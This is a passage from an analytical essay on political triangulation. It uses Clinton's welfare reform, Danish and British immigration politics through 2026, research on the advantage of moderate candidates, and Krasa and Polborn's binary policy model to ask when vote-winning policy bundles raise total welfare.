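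Polls at the time found large majorities for work requirements and time limits. This is good evidence that most people preferred some reform to the old system, but Clinton's 1994 plan would also have set a time limit, followed by subsidised work for people who could not find a job. When he signed the law, Clinton criticised parts of it, especially the cuts to food stamps and to legal immigrants' benefits, so by his own account it would have been better without those cuts.

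The stakes were also very unequal. The expected savings of about $54 billion over six years were roughly $90 a year for each American household, while a family on the old programme received an average of about $4,500 a year. But many families kept this income or replaced it with wages, and many taxpayers cared more about the principle that recipients should work than about the money. By 2000 the number of recipients had fallen by about half, more single mothers had jobs and child poverty was lower, partly because of a strong economy and larger tax credits. Later the programme became much less useful in hard times. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which favours more generous benefits, calculates that cash aid reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in 1996 and 21 in 2020. Whether the law raised total utility depends on how one weighs these effects, and one cannot infer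 the right weights from Clinton's margin of victory.

### Denmark's Social Democrats from 2015 to 2026

Mette Frederiksen became leader of Denmark's Social Democrats in 2015. She moved the party left on welfare and right on immigration, a combination that suits voters with strong left-wing views on some issues and strong right-wing views on others, like the voter in Ahler and Broockman's example. The table shows the results of the election just before she took over and the three since.

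| | 2015 | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 26.3% | 25.9% | 27.5% | 21.9% |
| Danish People's Party (anti-immigration) | 21.1% | 8.7% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Newer anti-immigration parties | – | 4.2% | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Seats for the five parties of the left and centre-left | 85 | 96 | 87 | 84 |

In 2019 the Social Democrats' vote fell slightly, but Frederiksen became prime minister because the left as a whole gained seats. Etzerodt and Kongshøj (2022) report in *The implosion of radical right populism and the path forward* that a substantial group of Danish People's Party voters moved to the Social Democrats that year. Since the Social Democrats' total hardly changed, they must have lost about as many other voters.

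*When Does Accommodation Work?* (Hjorth and Larsen, 2020) found the same pattern in a survey experiment with Danish voters. The Social Democrats' position on immigration was unclear at the time, so the researchers could vary what respondents believed it to be. A stricter position attracted opponents of immigration and drove away supporters of immigration. The voters it attracted came from right-wing parties, while those it drove away went to other left-wing parties, so total support for the parties that would back a Social Democratic government rose.

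The experiment changed only the party's perceived position, so it is much better evidence of cause and effect than the 2019 election result. By then the party had also moved left on welfare, which could have won back the same voters. The result depends on Denmark's party system, in which small allies win seats and can support the government. The experiment measured immediate reactions, so it can't show whether the new voters would stay. A review published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to that country's Social Democrats, concludes there is no solid evidence that the Danish approach strengthened the party or weakened the radical right.

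The 2026 election gives the sceptics more support. The Social Democrats had their worst result since 1903, and anti-immigration parties together rose from about 14 to 17 per cent. In *Mette Frederiksen takes the lead, but with no majority*, Levy (2026) thinks the strict line still helped contain the radical right, and blames the losses on domestic discontent after Frederiksen governed with parties from the centre and right. This explanation for the losses is plausible, since the party had done better before with much the same immigration policy.

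Frederiksen still stayed in office. After 69 days of talks, she formed a minority government with the Socialist People's Party, the Social Liberals and the centrist Moderates. The government relies on votes from the radical left. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Denmark's New "Four-Leaf Clover" Government* reports that the agreement gave the left important social and environmental policies but kept the restrictive immigration rules.

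Parties with very different views accepted these rules, which suggests that most voters want them, or at least that few parties think it safe to oppose them. This doesn't show whether the rules raise total utility. According to Noema's *Inside Denmark’s Hardline Immigration Experiment*, non-Western immigrants and their descendants are about 10 per cent of the population, and many Danish citizens of Arab descent feel targeted and estranged. If that 10 per cent lose from a policy and the other 90 per cent gain, it lowers total utility only if the average loss is more than nine times the average gain. A family that can't live together may well lose that much. But gains and losses don't divide so neatly by descent, and many of the people most affected can't vote in national elections because they aren't citizens.

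### British Labour and immigration since 2024

Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the 2024 election with only 33.7 per cent of the vote. After the anti-immigration party Reform UK made large gains in the local elections of May 2025, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced stricter immigration rules. These included ending the recruitment of care workers from overseas and doubling the usual wait for permanent settlement from five years to ten. Starmer warned that Britain risked becoming "an island of strangers".

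*Accommodating the Radical Right*, a paper that the political scientist Stuart Turnbull-Dugarte has presented at Oxford, measures the effect of that speech by comparing the same people's views before and after they were exposed to it. Whether and when people were exposed was close to random. The speech made Labour seem more right-wing and more opposed to immigration, as Starmer presumably intended, but support for Labour fell and support for Reform did not change. The design is strong, though it measures the response to one speech, not to years of stricter policy. Voters who doubted that Starmer meant it might have responded later to a fall in immigration.

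By late 2025 Labour was below 20 per cent in many polls and well behind Reform. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and kept most of the immigration plan. Reuters' *UK's Burnham says he agrees with principle of migration reform* (2026) reports that he stood by the plan's principles in October despite a backlash. Eastern Eye's *UK Immigration Reform* (2026) reports that his home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, defended the ten-year wait as the new standard in November. Yet Labour was back in first place by then. YouGov's *Voting intention, 22-23 November 2026* (2026) put it on 25 per cent, with the Conservatives and Reform on 22 each, and Opinium's *Voting intention 18th November 2026* (2026) gave it an eight-point lead.

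Labour lost support under one leader and recovered under another with much the same immigration policy, so the policy can't explain both changes. Burnham is better liked. Ipsos' *Political Pulse* (2026) found that 41 per cent of adults had a favourable view of him and 34 per cent an unfavourable one. For Mahmood, the minister most closely associated with the reforms, the figures were 15 and 41 per cent.

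Counting whole blocs makes the recovery look less impressive. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens together led the Conservatives and Reform by about 53 per cent of the vote to 38 in 2024, but by only 47 to 44 in YouGov's November poll. Their lead had shrunk from about 15 points to 3, although some Liberal Democrats would object to being counted with Labour. Losing voters to the Greens or the Liberal Democrats also hurts Labour under plurality voting, because votes for an ally are wasted in any constituency the ally doesn't win.

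Alternatives to the ten-year wait include the old five-year wait and a longer wait with exemptions. Jeffery (2026), in *Will Andy Burnham kill Shabana Mahmood’s immigration plans?*, mentions reports that Burnham was considering an exemption for care workers. Five more years of insecurity is a heavy loss to someone who has already settled in Britain, while most voters would gain or lose little from any one person's wait. Some of the people waiting can vote in general elections because they are Commonwealth citizens living in Britain. A poll only on whether immigration is too high doesn't measure how support differs between these policies.

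### Comparisons across many elections

Individual cases can mislead because parties tend to change position when they are already in trouble. *Does accommodation work?* (Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi, 2022) compared changes in more than 350 mainstream party manifestos with the radical right's results across 108 Western European elections between 1976 and 2017. Mainstream parties' moves towards stricter immigration policies had close to zero effect on the radical right's vote.

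The researchers also used surveys to trace 228 flows of voters between a mainstream party and the radical right. Stricter positions increased movement in both directions, but increased the radical right's gains more than its losses. The net effect was not clearly different from zero across the whole period, but by the 2010s stricter positions predicted a net loss of voters to the radical right. Mainstream parties that had taken a hard line before did no better.

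A common explanation is that copying a rival draws attention to the rival's best issue. The European Center for Populism Studies' *Why Starmer Could Not Outflank Reform UK* adds that a mainstream party that copies its opponents confirms that they noticed the problem first. But the manifestos weren't randomly assigned, so the figures may partly reflect threats that parties anticipated, though the main results held when the researchers controlled for changes in public opinion.

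These results are compatible with the Danish experiment. Krause and colleagues asked whether the radical right shrinks and whether the party that moves wins radical-right voters. Hjorth and Larsen also asked whether the left as a whole gains. Slow Boring's *What the research really says about immigration politics* makes a similar point about Germany, where reducing the radical right's vote and electing a left-wing government are different aims. A party could help elect a left-wing government by taking voters from the centre-right, even if the radical right's vote didn't fall.

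Votes gained by moving towards opponents may also be lost later. In *Catchall or Catch and Release?* (2013), Johannes Karreth, Jonathan Polk and Christopher Allen studied the centre-left parties that moved towards the middle in the 1990s, using evidence on voters in Britain, Germany and Sweden. They argue that the new supporters had little attachment to these parties and soon left, while the move had also weakened the loyalty of existing supporters. Labour's vote fell from 43 per cent in 1997 to 29 in 2010, and that of Germany's Social Democrats from 41 per cent in 1998 to 23 in 2009. Parties usually lose votes after years in government, and a financial crisis struck before both of the later elections, so the change of position probably explains only part of the decline. A leader might also reasonably accept such losses in return for a decade in power.

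### How much moderation helps American candidates

In *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015), Andrew Hall used US House primaries as something close to an experiment, comparing districts where the more extreme candidate narrowly won a party's nomination with districts where the more moderate one did. Between 1980 and 2010, nominating the more extreme candidate lowered the party's general-election vote share by 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points.

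In *Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?* (2018), Hall and Daniel Thompson found that turnout explained much of the drop in votes for extreme nominees. These nominees brought out the other party's supporters more than their own, the opposite of what activists usually promise.

More recent estimates of the moderates' advantage are smaller. Stephen Utych found in *Man Bites Blue Dog* (2020) that it had shrunk over several decades in House elections and had more or less disappeared. After the 2024 election, analysts publicly disputed its size. Split Ticket's analysts compared each candidate's result with what a typical candidate of the same party would have got in that district, and estimated that moderate Democrats did several points better than progressives. The political scientists Adam Bonica and Jake Grumbach and the data journalist G. Elliott Morris argued that the advantage is a point or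 two at most.

Much of the disagreement is about what to hold constant. Moderates more often run in competitive districts, where they may also raise more money and face different opponents. They may also be unusually good politicians, since a weak candidate would already have lost such a seat. The estimate changes when researchers adjust for these differences, and it also depends on whether they measure ideology by donors, votes in Congress or membership of a group. Hall's figure is for a large difference in ideology between two candidates in the same primary, so it should be larger than the effect of an average difference between party factions. Some published figures also look further apart than they are, because a one-point rise in a candidate's share of a two-party vote adds two points to the margin.

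Even a one-point advantage can matter, because about 7,000 votes in three districts decided which party controlled the House after the 2024 election. But it doesn't change who wins most seats, so it gives most candidates little reason to give up positions they care about.

Party can also outweigh a candidate's own positions. Krasa and Polborn (2007), in *Majority-Efficiency and Competition-Efficiency in a Binary Policy Model*, cite the 2006 Rhode Island Senate race. In exit polls, 63 per cent of voters approved of the Republican incumbent, Lincoln Chafee, and 51 per cent thought his positions were about right. He lost by 53 per cent to 47 because voters preferred Democratic control of the Senate by 63 per cent to 23.

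### Candidates who can move on only some issues

Chafee could choose his policies but could not stop being a Republican. *The binary policy model* (Krasa and Polborn, 2010) analyses elections like this, in which each candidate has a fixed position on some yes-or-no issues, because of party, personal background or past statements, and chooses freely on the others. Candidates in the model care only about winning. Krasa and Polborn call a platform majority-efficient if a majority prefers it to every other platform the same candidate could offer.

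Suppose one candidate has always supported a trade treaty and the other has always opposed it. Each can choose whether to promise a farm subsidy. The last two columns show how much each voter gains from getting their way on that issue.

| Share of voters | Treaty | Subsidy | Stake in the treaty | Stake in the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | For | Against | 10 | 6 |
| 29% | Against | Against | 10 | 6 |
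| 20% | For | For | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | Against | For | 1 | 5 |

If neither candidate promises the subsidy, the treaty's supporter wins 51 to 49. But the other candidate could then promise the subsidy, attract everyone who wants it and win 69 to 31. Both therefore promise it, and the treaty's supporter again wins 51 to 49. The subsidy goes ahead although 60 per cent of voters oppose it.

The subsidy promise also lowers total utility by 160 for every 100 voters, since 40 gain 5 each and 60 lose 6 each. The opponents care more about the subsidy than its supporters do, but they care even more about the treaty and so never switch. If each opponent lost only 2 from the subsidy instead of 6, the same promise would raise the total by 80. The candidates would behave the same way in both cases, because they respond to how an issue compares with a voter's other concerns, not to how much the voter has at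 stake. This is an extreme case of unequal responsiveness, in which core supporters have a weight of zero.

A candidate may also gain by taking a minority position when all voters give the issues the same weights. In another of Krasa and Polborn's examples, 70 per cent of voters agree with the first candidate on one fixed issue, and 60 per cent agree with the second on a more important fixed issue. The candidates can choose their positions on a third issue, where 55 per cent of voters favour one side. If both take the majority side, the second wins with 60 per cent. If only the second does, the first loses 6.6 per cent of the electorate but gains 18.9 per cent and wins with 52.3 per cent. The second candidate has more supporters who could be won over on this issue than the first does, so even a minority of them outnumbers the first candidate's losses.

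This switch isn't necessarily bad for voters. Suppose the three issues are worth 3, 4 and 2 to every voter. The first candidate's winning platform then gives the average voter 4.6, and the second candidate's gives 4.4. The best available platform, worth 4.8, is the first candidate's with the majority position on the free issue. That platform loses by 60 to 40, so the candidate has to adopt a slightly worse one to get elected.

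Krasa and Polborn also show that a voting rule that chooses better among fixed candidates can lead candidates to adopt worse platforms. In their example, 72 per cent of voters oppose a policy, but most voters who might switch between the two main candidates want it. In a runoff, both main candidates promise it. Under plurality, a third candidate with no chance of winning takes 18 per cent of the vote, including many of the people who want the policy, so the two main candidates drop it. A Condorcet method would give them the same incentive as the runoff here, because the contest between them would still decide the winner.

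Voters' support for a policy can depend on who would carry it out. A voter might want a large defence budget under a president who distrusts international organisations and a smaller one under a president who works well with them. Krasa and Polborn (2012), in *Political competition between differentiated candidates*, show that candidates may then promise different policies even if both only want to win. Copying the opponent's most popular policy is not always the best response, because voters may not want that policy from the candidate who copies it.

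### Why a good bundle may never be offered or believed

Candidates usually have to win their own party's nomination before they can offer a bundle of concessions to the electorate. Suppose a typical party member values a win on the party's traditional platform at 10, a win on the bundle at 6, and an opponent's victory at 0. The traditional platform has a 40 per cent chance of winning and the bundle 60 per cent. The traditional platform is then worth 4 to the member on average (0.4 × 10) and the bundle 3.6 (0.6 × 6), so the member prefers the traditional platform even though it is more likely to lose. The bundle would need more than a two-thirds chance of winning to get the nomination, however much other voters would gain from it.

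Clinton avoided this problem because he had no serious challenger in the 1996 primaries, but Burnham had to deal with it. In June, during Labour's leadership contest, Jarvis (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham considering abandoning one of Shabana Mahmood’s most toxic immigration reforms* that Burnham might drop part of the plan. By mid-July, with the job secure, Burnham was signalling that he might keep the reforms with adjustments, as Nerozzi (2026) describes in *Andy Burnham will back immigration crackdown when he becomes PM*.

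Even after a contest, activists limit what leaders can do because they supply much of a party's money and labour, and legislators can refuse to pass what the leader promised. In November, *Can Mahmood thread the needle on migration reform?* (Barker, 2026) still described opposition to the settlement changes from within Labour as well as from other parties.

Such open disagreement also makes a concession harder to believe. Suppose a promise would benefit 100 of a party's opponents by 5 each and harm 100 of its supporters by 3 each, a net gain of 200. The opponents have distrusted the party for years and see a 30 per cent chance that it will keep its word. Its supporters take the leader more seriously and put the chance at 70 per cent. The expected gain to the opponents is then 150 and the expected loss to the supporters is 210, so the promise loses votes if both groups respond equally to expected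 gains and losses. Something like this may have happened to Starmer, whose speech put off Labour voters without attracting Reform's.

A leader can gain credibility by acting before the election, as Clinton did with the welfare law, or by accepting a loss that an insincere leader would avoid. But voters who have seen promises broken may want stronger proof. Before the 2010 election, Britain's Liberal Democrats signed pledges to vote against any rise in university tuition fees. They then joined a coalition government that nearly tripled the maximum fee, and 27 of their legislators voted for the increase. Their share of the vote fell from 23 per cent in 2010 to 8 per cent in 2015, though they would have lost many left-wing voters anyway by joining a Conservative-led government.

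Bundles are especially prone to this problem. Once in office, a leader has more reason to keep promises to factions that might still switch sides than to factions that won't. Voters who expect this will discount part of the bundle from the start.

### Factions with nowhere else to go

In the treaty example, the 60 per cent who oppose the subsidy could lose up to 10 each before they considered changing sides. Either candidate could therefore take a great deal from them to win a few other votes. The political scientist Paul Frymer argued in *Uneasy Alliances* (1999) that African Americans have often been in this position. Republicans made little effort to win their votes, so Democrats could take them for granted and court white swing voters instead. In 1996, the year of the welfare law, Clinton won about 84 per cent of the Black vote.

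Such a faction still has some power. Its members can stay at home, which reduces the party's margin half as much as switching to the other side, or they can vote in primaries. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people with nowhere else to go have the strongest reason to fight inside the party, and that this can pull its platform away from the median voter. This worked for activists with time and money to spare, but it is less useful to people who move often, work irregular hours or lack the information to follow a nomination contest.

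Proportional representation also makes it less risky for voters to switch parties. Danish left-wing voters who disliked the Social Democrats' new position could support the Socialist People's Party, which won 11.6 per cent of the vote in 2026 and entered the government. The party got concessions on social and environmental policy, but not on immigration. British voters can switch to the Greens or the Liberal Democrats, but under plurality voting they may help elect the candidate they like least.

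None of these options helps people who can't vote or whose votes no possible government needs. Anyone assessing a triangulating leader's bundle should therefore list the factions that got nothing and find out why. Leaving them out may have done little harm if they had little at stake. But if they had a lot at stake and could not credibly threaten to leave, the votes the leader won don't measure what they lost.
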